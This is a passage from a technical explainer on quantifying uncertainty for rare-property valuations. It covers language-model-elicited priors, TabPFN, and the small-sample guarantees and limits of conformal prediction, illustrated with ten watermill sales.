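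Much of the shared error arises because the models tend to give the effect of each feature on its own, while a regression needs its effect with the others held fixed. Houses with more bathrooms cost more partly because they are larger, so a model that gives both size and bathrooms their full separate effects counts some of the value twice. This mistake accounted for 97 percent of the squared error in Gemini's centres on the California benchmark. Telling the model to hold the other features fixed, and giving it the correlations between them, hardly helped. Claude was the only frontier model in the study, so two frontier models might make less similar errors, although Zou and Liu don't expect this.

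### Letting the data set the spread

The models' stated spreads were unreliable here too, as Hobor and colleagues found for survey figures. Depending on the model and dataset, their 95 percent ranges contained anywhere from 10 to 100 percent of the true coefficients. Zou and Liu therefore tested a method that keeps the model's centres but chooses the spread that makes the observed data most probable. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula is

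τ² = average squared gap between the data's estimates and the model's centres − noise variance

with zero replacing any negative result. Large gaps give a wide spread, so the data dominate. Small gaps give a narrow one, so the centres dominate. This is a version of James and Stein's rule that shrinks towards the model's answers, and with five or more uncorrelated coefficients the same guarantee holds, however bad the centres are. The method can still do worse than a standard prior centred on zero.

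The method needs several quantities to compare, but the lender has only one gap for the mills, the 2.1 points between 6 and 3.9 percent. The square of that gap is well below the noise variance of 20.3, so the formula would give a spread of zero and the lender would accept the model's 6 percent without question. The lender could also ask the model about chapels, warehouses and farmhouses, but if the model was right about those, the lender would trust it on mills too, even if it was wrong about them.

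Mixing the model's prior with a broad one can work for a single quantity. Suppose the lender gives equal weight to the model's prior and to a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 10 points. Bayes' rule then raises the weight of whichever prior made the observed sales more probable. With the actual average of 3.9 percent, the weight on the model's prior rises to 65 percent. If the ten mills had averaged −15 percent, that weight would have fallen to 1 percent.

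Zou and Liu measured the harm from bad priors by drawing true coefficients at random, so that the feature names carried no useful information. With 20 rows, using Claude's centres and spreads worsened the log score by 0.095 compared with a broad prior, which scored 0.630. Estimating the spread from the data cut this harm to 0.023, and the mixture cut it to 0.010. The size of the reduction depends on which broad prior is used for comparison, and this one happened to suit the random coefficients well. Compared with a prior twice as wide, neither remedy did measurable harm.

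The remedies also worked on the outside datasets. Estimating the spread from the data reduced the harm from 17.5 to 4.3 percent on the air-quality data and from 57 to 2 percent on the pollen data. When the model's centres were good, however, its own spreads did 0.5 to 2.5 percent better. The mixture kept 92 percent of the gain on the New York sales. An all-or-nothing test, which used the model's prior only if it was close enough to the data, did worse than the mixture and accepted the harmful air-quality prior every time.

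These choices matter less for a single sale. With 20 rows, 90 percent prediction intervals covered 88 percent of new outcomes using the models' own centres and spreads, and 89 percent using the broad prior. The models' ranges for the coefficients contained them only 60 to 81 percent of the time. As with shrinkage, an overconfident prior damages the lender's averages more than the range for one mill.

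### Networks trained on simulated tables

A prior-fitted network takes its prior from a simulator. The best-known example is TabPFN. During training, a program generates millions of artificial tables, each with its own random rule connecting the columns to an outcome. The network receives some complete rows and predicts the missing outcomes in the others, and training adjusts its weights to improve its score. When a user supplies a real table, the network takes it as a prompt and returns a full probability distribution over the outcome for each new row, without further training.

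Under a proper score such as the log score, the best possible predictions are the ones Bayes' rule gives with the simulator as the prior. A perfectly trained network would therefore be calibrated on average across tables like the simulated ones, but nobody can say in advance whether a table of ten mill sales is like them.

TabPFN predicts well from tens of rows. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) compared two versions of TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, with about twenty other methods. On samples of 50 rows, with a quarter held out for testing, the most accurate distributions came from one of these three models on 32 of 39 datasets. The TabPFN versions ranked between fourth and fifth on average for calibration, but fell to between seventh and ninth with 5,000 rows or more.

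A method can rank above other poorly calibrated methods and still be poorly calibrated itself, because ranks don't show how far its coverage is from its target. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applies TabPFN to numerical summaries of images, text and sound. With at least 20 examples of each class, TabPFN had a lower calibration error than all eight alternatives.

General patterns don't replace knowledge of the subject. Zou and Liu found that with 20 of the New York sales, TabPFN's prediction error was 7 percent higher than that of the regression with Gemini's prior. But on the California data, TabPFN's error was less than half that of the best standard prior, because TabPFN did much better on the few extreme cases.

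In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients whose true risks were known and compared three such networks with a form of logistic regression designed for rare events. In the hardest setting, the training data held 200 patients, of whom about six had the event. Logistic regression was badly overconfident there. In one scenario, it predicted differences between patients' log-odds that were about twice as large as the true ones. TabPFN-3.5 was closer to the true risks, but its advantage was clear in only four of 48 scenarios, all with about six events. In the other 44, the two were equivalent within margins Ebrahim had set in advance.

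Correcting the networks with a few more cases often made their calibration worse. When Ebrahim recalibrated TabPFN on 100 new patients, its average calibration error rose in one scenario from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. A lender who recalibrated it on ten mills would probably get an even worse result. On real patients, every model failed when the event was more or less common in the test population than in the training population. The end of a property boom would cause the same kind of failure.

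TabPFN's ranges can also be too narrow. Across nine examples in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), its unadjusted ranges covered 88 to 95 percent of outcomes, while ranges adjusted by conformal prediction covered about 95 percent in all nine. That adjustment needs a calibration set, and the lender's has only ten cases.

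## What does conformal prediction guarantee with ten or fifty comparables?

Ten mill sales are enough for conformal prediction to give the new mill an 80 or 90 percent range, but not a 95 percent one. The method, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a model's past errors into ranges with guaranteed average coverage. It doesn't require a prior or normally distributed errors, and the guarantee holds even if the model is poor. It does require the new mill's error to be exchangeable with the other ten, which may not be true of an unusual building, but we will assume it for now.

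### The algorithm and its proof

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration cases apart from the training data. Write α for the miss rate the user will accept, such as 0.1 for a 90 percent range, and n for the number of calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps, which for the mill are:

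1. Train a model, or take one that already exists, without using the calibration cases.
2. Give each calibration case a score that is high when the model was badly wrong. For the mills, the score is the size of the error as a percentage of the valuation, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
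4. For the new case, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

The first step would fail if a language model had read about the ten sales during training, because its errors on those mills would probably be smaller than its error on a mill it had never read about.

The proof takes only a few lines. Put the new mill's score in with the other ten and sort all eleven. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places. It is no higher than the k-th smallest of the other ten exactly when it takes one of the first k places, and the probability of that is

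k / (n + 1)

Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at least 1 − α. Rounding k up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to it, and tied scores can only raise it. The argument does not depend on how the errors are distributed or how the model works.

The same reasoning applies to the two ranges suggested for the mill at the start, which used signed errors. Ten errors divide the number line into eleven gaps, and the new error is equally likely to fall in any of them. The range from −18 to +31 percent spans nine gaps, so it has a 9/11, or 82 percent, chance of containing the new error. The range from −9 to +19 percent contains eight of the ten old errors but spans only seven gaps, so its chance is 7/11, or 64 percent.

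### The watermill's ranges

Sorted by size, the ten errors are 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 18, 19 and 31 percent. The table shows the resulting ranges around the 800,000-euro valuation.

| Level requested | k | Threshold, percent | Range, in euros | Average coverage, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6 | 9 | 728,000 to 872,000 | 55 |
| 70 percent | 8 | 18 | 656,000 to 944,000 | 73 |
| 80 percent | 9 | 19 | 648,000 to 952,000 | 82 |
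| 90 percent | 10 | 31 | 552,000 to 1,048,000 | 91 |
| 95 percent | 11 | infinite | any price | 100 |

The 90 percent range is about 17 percent wider than the one calculated earlier from a bell curve and shrinkage. In return, the owner doesn't have to assume anything about the shape of the errors.

With so few cases, the range widens in large jumps as the requested coverage rises. An 81 percent range extends 19 percent either side of the valuation, while an 82 percent range extends 31 percent. The 90 percent range also depends entirely on the one sale that the model got most wrong. If that sale had never happened, the lender would have nine errors, k would be 9, and the 90 percent range would extend only 19 percent either side, with an equally valid guarantee.

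The range is finite only if k is at most n, so n must be at least (1 − α)/α. A 90 percent range needs at least 9 cases, a 95 percent range 19 and a 99 percent range 99. A better model would not reduce these numbers. Even if the model had missed every mill by only a tenth of a percent, ten sales would still give an infinite 95 percent range, because the highest level ten cases can support is 10/11, or about 91 percent. If the lender also had to use five of the ten mills to train the model, the other five could support at most 5/6, or about 83 percent.

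The choice of score affects how useful the ranges are. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a score that divides each error by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose the model gave a range of 10 percent either side for each of the ten mills, but 15 percent for the new one because its file contains less information. The ninth-smallest score is 19/10, or 1.9, so the 80 percent range for the new mill becomes 1.9 × 15, or 28.5 percent either side. Average coverage is correct even if the model's uncertainty estimates are random noise, but hard cases reliably get wider ranges than easy ones only if those estimates are a good guide to its errors.

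The lender has to choose the score before seeing the errors. Ignoring the errors' signs gave a range 38 percentage points wide, and keeping the signs gave a range 49 points wide, each with an 82 percent chance of containing the new error. A lender who tried both and kept the narrower range would lose the guarantee, because the proof assumes a rule that treats all eleven cases alike.

### How far one calibration set can stray

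The 91 percent chance is an average over both new mills and the different sets of ten mills the lender might have had. Once the lender has these ten errors, the threshold stays at 31 percent. The true coverage of the lender's range is then the fixed but unknown share of future mills that will sell within 31 percent of their valuations.

We can work out how much true coverage varies between calibration sets. Replace each error with its percentile among all the errors that the model would make on such mills. If the errors are independent and come from a continuous distribution, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of that distribution. The true coverage is the k-th smallest of n such percentiles, which follows a known distribution:

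true coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The mean of true coverage is k/(n + 1), as in the proof. For the mill's 90 percent range, n and k are both 10, so the threshold is the largest of the ten errors. True coverage is below 85 percent only if all ten errors are among the smallest 85 percent of possible errors, which has a probability of 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20 percent.

The next table gives the chance, in percent, that the true coverage of a 90 percent range falls below three levels.

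| Calibration cases | Below 90 percent | Below 85 percent | Below 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 20 | 11 |
| 30 | 41 | 15 | 4 |
| 50 | 43 | 11 | 2 |
| 100 | 45 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 47 | 1.5 | under 0.1 |

As the number of calibration cases grows, the chance that true coverage falls below 90 percent rises towards one half, but large shortfalls become rarer. This is because true coverage gathers closely around 90 percent, on both sides. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which usually keeps true coverage between 88 and 92 percent.

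Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, found almost exactly this pattern in real data. They trained a model on 10,000 small images of colon tissue to recognise nine tissue types, two associated with cancer. When the outcome is a label, conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels, such as "normal colon mucosa" and "cancer-associated stroma", instead of a range. The researchers split some of the remaining images into many small calibration sets, calibrated the model separately on each, and measured each version's coverage on other images.

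Average coverage was above the 90 percent target, as the theory guarantees. But 19 percent of the ten-image calibration sets gave coverage below 85 percent, close to the 20 percent the Beta distribution predicts. With 200 images in each set, this shortfall disappeared. Kladny and colleagues object that the usual guarantee fits a hospital that collects a new calibration set before each round of predictions, while real hospitals would calibrate once and use the model on many patients. They worry that doctors who hear that the guarantee holds for any number of cases will think ten are enough.

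A lender who uses the same ten mills to set price ranges for a hundred new ones has the same problem. If true coverage were known to be 91 percent, the chance of fewer than 80 of the hundred prices falling inside their ranges would be under one in a thousand. The chance is about 11 percent because the true coverage is uncertain, and an unlucky set of ten makes all hundred ranges too narrow.

Even these figures assume that the ten errors are independent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) shows that dependence between calibration cases changes the distribution of true coverage. Ten sales from the same valley and the same boom might therefore give no better protection than five or six independent ones.

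Ramos and colleagues also show that average coverage can differ from k/(n + 1) by no more than the distance between the actual distribution of true coverage and the Beta distribution. They measure this distance by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that recording errors spoil one calibration set in ten, so that it gives ranges with 50 percent coverage instead of the usual 91. A tenth of the probability then moves by about 41 points, so average coverage falls by about 4 points, to 87 percent.

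### Corrections for small samples

A user can ask for more than the right average. In *Conformal Tradeoffs*, Zwart (2026) describes a small-sample beta correction for users who want true coverage of at least 1 − α with a stated confidence, 1 − δ. The method goes through the sorted calibration scores and picks the smallest one that meets this condition under the Beta distribution:

P(Beta(k, n + 1 − k) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ

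With 50 cases, the standard 90 percent range uses the 46th-smallest score, and there is a 43 percent chance that its true coverage is below 90 percent. If the user will accept at most a 10 percent chance, the 48th score is not quite enough, at 11 percent, so the correction uses the 49th, which gives 3 percent. Zwart also simulated batches of 100 new cases. Fewer than 90 outcomes fell inside their ranges in 40 percent of the simulations with the standard method and in 5 percent with the correction.

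The correction widens the ranges. If the errors on fifty mills followed a bell curve centred on zero with the same 14-point scatter as before, the standard range would typically extend about 24 percent either side of a valuation and the corrected range about 30 percent. The correction would therefore widen the range by about 25 percent with fifty cases, compared with about 15 percent with 100. In an example from SSBC's *Theory and Deployment Guide*, which accompanies Zwart's software, the target is 90 percent, and the software sets the nominal level at 93.5 percent for a class with 92 cases and 91.3 percent for a class with 908.

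Zwart measured how much the beta correction enlarges prediction sets on Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests that label chemicals as toxic or not. A set that contains both labels is useless. The average set held 1.41 labels with the standard method and 1.54 with the beta correction. If no sets were empty, the share of useless ones rose from 41 to 54 percent. An older correction, based on an inequality that holds for every possible threshold at once, produced sets with 1.78 labels on average. The beta correction produces smaller sets because it uses the exact distribution for the one threshold that the user needs.

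With ten mills, the correction can't deliver 90 percent coverage at any useful level of confidence. The most cautious finite choice is the largest error, and the highest coverage it can guarantee with confidence 1 − δ is

δ^(1/n)

With ten cases, the lender can be 90 percent confident that ranges of 31 percent either side will contain at least 79 percent of mill prices (0.1^(1/10) ≈ 0.79). Guaranteeing at least 90 percent coverage with the same confidence takes at least 22 cases, compared with 9 for the average guarantee. For 95 percent coverage, the minimums are 45 and 19 cases, and for 99 percent they are 230 and 99.

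Engineers face the same problem when they replace slow simulations with fast approximate models. An aircraft designer, for example, may have plenty of data overall but only a few test points for one part of a wing. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues propose a method in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025). They choose a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence level, then find the threshold from the Beta distribution. For a long run of future cases, this is Zwart's rule. If the ranges become too wide to use, they suggest accepting a lower minimum coverage or less confidence.

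They also show how to run the calculation backwards from an existing range, which is more useful for the mills. The lender's 80 percent range used the ninth-smallest error, 19 percent. With 90 percent confidence, its true coverage is at least 66 percent. The wider range, 31 percent either side, has a true coverage of at least 74 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The lender can report these figures next to the nominal levels without changing the ranges.

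Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, derive a similar correction from Bayes' rule. Ten errors divide the percentile scale into eleven gaps whose sizes are unknown but add up to 1. Before anyone sees the errors, every division into eleven gaps is equally likely, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The standard method uses only the average gap size, 1/11. Snell and Griffiths use the whole distribution of gap sizes to choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below the target with, say, 95 percent probability. For plain ranges, this gives the same Beta distribution, and therefore the same threshold, as Zwart's rule.

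Their method also covers losses other than a simple miss, as long as the loss has a known upper limit. For example, a lender might care about the share of each loan that a sale fails to repay. One simulation with ten calibration cases aimed to keep the expected loss below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard method averaged 0.34 but exceeded the target in 21 percent of 10,000 trials. The Bayesian version exceeded it in 0.1 percent of trials, although its users would have accepted 5 percent. Its mean loss was 0.18, so it was much more cautious than necessary.

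In a test with more data, Snell and Griffiths used 1,000 calibration images to set how many labels a model should give to photographs of everyday objects, while limiting the share of objects it missed. The standard method exceeded the limit in 44 percent of trials and gave an average of 2.93 labels. The Bayesian version exceeded it in 5 percent of trials and gave only slightly more labels, 3.04 on average. An older method never exceeded the limit but gave 3.57.

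### Is the average guarantee enough for one decision?

The owner of the mill uses the ten errors once, for one sale, so there is a good argument that the average guarantee is what the owner needs. The 10/11 probability accounts for uncertainty in both the calibration set and the new sale. It includes the 20 percent chance that true coverage is below 85 percent and the larger chance that it is above 90 percent. Since only one price will be compared with the range, an unlucky calibration set can't cause repeated failures. The objection by Kladny and colleagues concerns people who calibrate once and predict many times, so it applies to the lender but not to the owner.

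A corrected range would give the owner confidence about a long-run rate that they will never experience. It would also be less informative: with fifty earlier sales instead of ten, the correction would make the range about a quarter wider and lower the chance of a miss from about 10 to about 4 percent. An owner who wants a 4 percent chance of a miss can ask for a 96 percent range instead.

The opposing argument is that the owner already knows the ten errors, while the guarantee describes the chances before anyone knew them. Suppose all ten errors had been below 4 percent, even though the same model usually missed the prices of chapels and farmhouses by about 14 percent. The 90 percent range would then extend less than 4 percent either side of the valuation. The guarantee would still be valid, because other calibration sets would have given ranges wider than necessary. But anyone who knew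 the model's record on other buildings would suspect that the small errors on the ten mills were luck, and would give the range much less than a 91 percent chance of containing the price.

If the model's errors on mills followed a bell curve centred on zero with their observed scatter of 14.2 points, a range of 31 percent either side would contain about 97 percent of prices. Conformal prediction does not use the scatter or shape of the errors. It sets the range at 31 percent because that is the largest error, however far it is from the second largest, 19 percent.

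Snell and Griffiths argue against average guarantees with a story from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. An astronaut leaving for Mars is told about the average life of "an imaginary population of space vehicles like yours", but wants to know the probability that this particular spacecraft will work. The story is persuasive, but the same objection applies to the corrections. Being 90 percent confident that at least 79 percent of a population of mills will sell within their ranges doesn't give the probability that this mill will. Snell and Griffiths' own bound holds for every prior compatible with the errors, so it also leaves out anything specific the owner knows about mills.

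An owner who knows only the ten errors can reasonably treat the 91 percent as the chance for this sale. If the owner also knows how the model performs on similar buildings, they should adjust that figure, which requires a prior or a model of the errors. The adjusted figure is only as good as those assumptions.

The lender with a hundred mills has a stronger reason to use a correction, because one unlucky calibration set affects every loan. Using the same ten sales, the owner can assume a 91 percent chance that the price will fall between 552,000 and 1,048,000 euros, while the lender should plan for the possibility that only 79 of every 100 prices will fall inside such ranges. Neither figure limits how far outside the range a price may fall. A mill that sells for 500,000 euros and one that sells for 200,000 each count as one miss, but the lender would lose much more on the second.

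## Can a coverage guarantee hold for the unusual case itself?

A lender who doesn't want to rely on ten mills could calibrate on all kinds of building together. Suppose a tenth of the lender's sales are odd buildings such as mills and chapels, and the rest are ordinary houses. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 14.2 points on the odd buildings and 5 points on the houses. If both sets of errors follow bell curves centred on zero, a range of 9.6 percent either side of the valuation will contain 90 percent of all prices, as guaranteed. But out of 100 sales, it will typically contain the price for 85 of the 90 houses and only 5 of the 10 odd buildings, so the owner of a mill has an even chance of a price outside the range.

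The same thing happens with real data. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) calibrated a spam filter to leave out the true label 5 percent of the time. Over eight runs, it left out the true label for 3.6 percent of genuine emails and 9.1 percent of spam.

Keeping ranges narrow on average can make the problem worse. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, consider using one known quantity to predict another when the two are unrelated and both follow bell curves. The smallest region that contains 90 percent of the pairs is a circle. When the known quantity is at its average, the circle gives a range with 97 percent coverage. At two standard deviations from the average, coverage falls to 56 percent, and beyond about 2.15 standard deviations the range is empty. The range should have been the same width everywhere, because the known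 quantity carries no information about the other.

The owner wants conditional coverage, which means that for every building

P(price falls in the range, given this building's features) ≥ 1 − α

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95 percent of patients on average. The forecasts could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients.

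### Why no method can cover every point

Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful form of conditional coverage is possible without assumptions about the distribution, and Vovk proved a version of the same result. A method that has conditional coverage for every possible distribution must, at least 1 − α of the time, give an infinitely long range to almost any case whose exact description has no chance of recurring. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) restates this as a requirement that every price, however absurd, fall inside the range at least 1 − α of the time.

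For a 90 percent range, the proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a method gives mills like this one a finite range more than 10 percent of the time.
2. Take a group of buildings around this one that is too rare to appear in the data. If the group makes up one sale in 100,000, a sample of a thousand sales will include none of it 99 percent of the time.
3. Imagine a second world that differs only in this group, where prices are spread over an interval so enormous that any finite range will almost certainly miss.
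4. The data almost always look the same in both worlds, so the method still gives finite ranges more than 10 percent of the time in the second world. Nearly all of them miss, so coverage in the group is below 90 percent.

A method can meet the requirement by giving the range "any price" 90 percent of the time and an empty range otherwise, but these ranges are useless. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same impossibility result using the theory of statistical tests.

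The second world is implausible, since prices of mills near this one surely don't run into the trillions. The theorem doesn't apply if we assume that similar buildings have similar errors. Lei and Wasserman give a method whose coverage approaches the target at every point as data accumulate, if the distribution is smooth enough. But that doesn't ensure good coverage with only ten sales, and ten sales can't confirm the smoothness. The theorem also doesn't apply if exactly the same description keeps recurring, as it might for identical flats in a large block.

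Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to require coverage only in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, rather than at every point. A crude way to achieve this is to lower the average miss rate from α to αδ. Even if all the misses fell in one group of size δ, the miss rate in that group would be at most α. With this method, 95 percent coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of the population requires average coverage of 99.5 percent. They proved that no method that works for all such groups and all distributions can do essentially better on average interval width.

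If one sale in 10,000 is a converted mill, then 90 percent coverage for every group of that size requires 99.999 percent average coverage. A conformal range at that level needs at least 99,999 calibration cases. If the errors on all buildings followed one bell curve, the range would be 2.7 times as wide as a 90 percent range, even for ordinary houses.

The lender can meet the requirement if it lists a limited set of groups in advance. Barber and colleagues work out a threshold for each listed group that contains the new case, and use the largest. However, the groups must be simple relative to the amount of data. Suppose the lender wants coverage for every cluster of similar buildings, meaning all buildings within some distance of a given one. If the files describe each building with at least 2n + 1 numbers, where n is the number of past sales, a slightly stronger form of this requirement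 is as hard to meet as coverage for arbitrary groups. With ten past sales, 2n + 1 is 21, and a surveyor's report contains more numbers than that.

### Separate calibration for each class

The simplest workable remedy is to calibrate each class on its own cases, a method often called Mondrian conformal prediction. The lender would set the range for mills using only errors on mills, and do the same for chapels. Vovk proved that the usual guarantee then holds within each class if the cases are exchangeable. In the spam experiment, separate calibration brought the error rates to 5.10 percent for email and 5.15 percent for spam.

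The nine-case minimum for a 90 percent range then applies to each class. Vovk suggests keeping a typical class above about 100 cases. The range based on ten mills is already class-wise, but its 91 percent coverage is an average over converted mills, so it isn't a guarantee for mills with a licence to sell electricity in particular. If the lender narrowed the class to the four mills on the same river, a finite range could guarantee at most 80 percent coverage.

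This problem becomes severe when many classes are rare, as in plant identification. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) used Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species. A few species have thousands of photographs and many have only a handful, a pattern known as a long tail. The method returns a set of possible species, with a target of 90 percent average coverage.

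| Method | Average species in a set | Species with coverage of 50 percent or less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.57 | 421 |
| Prevalence-adjusted | 2.57 | 180 |
| Class-wise | 780 | 0 |

The standard method gives short lists, but for more than a third of species, the list leaves out the correct species at least half the time. The class-wise method avoids this by listing most of the species in the collection. Any species with fewer than nine calibration photographs has an infinite threshold, so it goes into every list.

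Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. One, the prevalence-adjusted method, divides the model's probability for a species by how common that species is. Suppose the model gives a photograph a 60 percent chance of showing a daisy that makes up 5 percent of the collection, and a 2 percent chance of showing an orchid that makes up 0.01 percent. The daisy scores 12 and the orchid 200, so the orchid enters the set first. If the model's probabilities were perfect, this rule would give the highest possible average coverage for a given average set size, with each species counted equally. Its guarantee still covers only the average over photographs. Ding and colleagues also gave extra weight to 33 species at risk of extinction, which raised coverage for those species with a mild increase in set size and no discernible loss of coverage for other species.

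Their other method mixes the class-wise threshold with the standard one. A species enters a set if 1 minus its probability is below the threshold, so a threshold of 1 admits every species. If the standard threshold is 0.8, a mixture with 99 percent weight on a class-wise threshold of 1 gives 0.998, which excludes any species with a probability below 0.2 percent. That small change reduced the average set from 780 species to 7.6, and from 7,430 to 55.8 on a second collection with 8,142 species of plants and animals. The guarantee weakens to 1 − 2α, or 80 percent here, although coverage stayed close to 90 percent in the experiments.

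These coverage figures are uncertain for rare species because 69 percent of the plant species have fewer than ten test photographs. Ding and colleagues got similar overall results on a reduced collection with 100 test photographs per species, but that collection leaves out the rarest species.

Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, made it harder for common classes to enter a prediction set when the model ranks them low. On a long-tailed dataset of everyday photographs, this cut the coverage gap between common and rare classes from 2.18 to 1.11 points. A variant that adjusts each class by its frequency reduced the average gap for individual classes only from 19.0 to 15.9 points.

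The remedies for plants only partly work for the mill. A botanist doesn't know whether the plant is rare, so adding a few rare candidates to the list helps. The owner knows that the building is a mill but needs to know how wide the range for it should be. Working that out requires more data on errors for mills, or for something sufficiently like them.

### Weighting comparables by similarity

The lender could keep all the sales and give more weight to those that resemble the mill. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) analyses this for weights between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance. The new case gets a weight of 1, so each old case has the share

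w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σw)

where Σw is the sum of the old cases' weights. The threshold is the smallest error such that the cases with errors up to that size hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The new case's own error is unknown and counts as infinite, so a finite range is possible only up to a level of Σw/(1 + Σw).

If the cases aren't exchangeable, coverage may fall below 1 − α, but by no more than

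lost coverage ≤ Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ measures how easily someone who saw only the list of errors could tell that the i-th error had changed places with the new one. It is 0 if the swap makes no detectable difference and 1 if it is always obvious. A common rule of thumb, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also uses, gives the number of equally weighted cases that the weighted ones are worth:

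effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose the lender gives each of the ten mills a weight of 1 and adds a thousand ordinary houses with a lower weight. Let d be 0 for the mills and 0.6 for the houses.

| Weight of each house | Effective sample size | Highest finite level, percent | Most coverage that could be lost, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90.9 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 12 | 91.7 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 95.2 | 29 |
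| 0.1 | 605 | 99.1 | 54 |
| 1 | 1,010 | 99.9 | 59 |

A weight small enough to limit the possible loss of coverage to 5 points adds the equivalent of only two sales, while one large enough to allow a 95 percent range could reduce its true coverage to 66 percent. The bound is a worst case, and the actual loss might be much smaller. For example, if the model's errors were larger on houses than on mills, adding houses would make the range too wide. But the lender can't estimate d well from ten mills, and nobody can estimate it from the new mill alone, which will provide only one error, and only after it sells.

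Weighting can restore the full guarantee in one situation, called covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) assumes that the mix of cases changes while the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. Suppose mills make up 1 percent of a thousand past sales but will make up 20 percent of next year's loans. The correct weight is the new share divided by the old one, so each mill gets a weight of 20 and every other building about 0.81. The thousand weighted sales then give about as much information as 215 unweighted ones. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where cases in a rare group have a weight of 21. Any bound that scales with the largest weight effectively divides the size of that example's calibration set by 21.

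This guarantee covers next year's loans as a whole, not the mills separately. It also requires the lender to know the new mix of loans. The owner has only one building and would have to decide which population it comes from, which is the reference class problem again.

Localised conformal prediction weights calibration cases by how close they are to the new case, then adjusts the level to preserve average coverage. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Enhanced localized conformal prediction with imperfect auxiliary information*, show that it breaks down when few calibration cases are nearby, because almost all the weights are then close to zero and the range depends on two or three errors. Widening the neighbourhood makes the range more stable but less specific to the case.

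Min and colleagues use auxiliary data from a related source to estimate how errors vary with the features, but they use only the real cases for the final calibration, so the average guarantee holds no matter how misleading the auxiliary data are. Simply pooling the two datasets could break even that guarantee. In their simulations, local coverage improved and the ranges narrowed.

Chen and Li (2026) divide the work in a similar way in *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*. They use a language model or other predictor to predict outcomes for many cases where the true outcome is unknown. From these predictions they learn where errors tend to be large, correcting for the predictor's bias using cases where the true outcome is also known. They keep a separate set of true outcomes for the final calibration. Coverage became more even across cases on eight standard datasets. But ten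 mills are too few to divide between learning and calibration, and even perfect average coverage across mills would not guarantee coverage for this one.

### Borrowing from related tasks

A lender with sales of many building types could learn how errors on a few sales of one type usually relate to errors on the rest. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, developed a method for this. For the mills, it would work like this:

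1. Take many other building types with plenty of sales, and split them into training types and calibration types.
2. On the training types, teach a network to predict the 90th percentile of a type's errors from only ten of its sales.
3. On the calibration types, measure how far the network's predictions are from the true percentiles, and find the correction that gives 90 percent coverage on average across types.
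4. Give the network the ten mills, add the correction to its prediction and use the result as the threshold.

Fisch and colleagues tested their method with 16 examples per class or task and a 95 percent coverage target. For photographs with ten possible labels, ordinary conformal prediction had to include all ten, while their method included 3.80 on average. For relations between people or things named in a sentence, the average fell from 10 labels to 1.65. For the activity of chemical compounds, their method narrowed the predicted range from infinite to 3.44 units on a logarithmic scale. Average coverage was at least 95 percent in all three tests.

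The building types must be exchangeable with one another, and coverage holds only on average across them. A range could cover 95 percent of prices for chapels and warehouses but only 50 percent for mills, which is the problem the method was supposed to solve. The method also requires data on many building types instead of many mills. The nine-case minimum for a 90 percent range now applies to calibration types, and the lender needs other types for training. Fisch and colleagues had 296 sets of chemical measurements, and few lenders have records on nearly that many building types.

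### Synthetic calibration data

The lender might instead use a generative model to invent a thousand mill sales. If these were unrealistic, treating them as real would invalidate the guarantee. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the damage by checking the synthetic errors against the real ones.

The method first calculates how the real errors should rank among the synthetic ones if both came from the same distribution. It then takes the threshold from the synthetic errors, but keeps it between two of the real errors. The user sets how strict this check is with a parameter, β, and a smaller β gives the synthetic data more influence.

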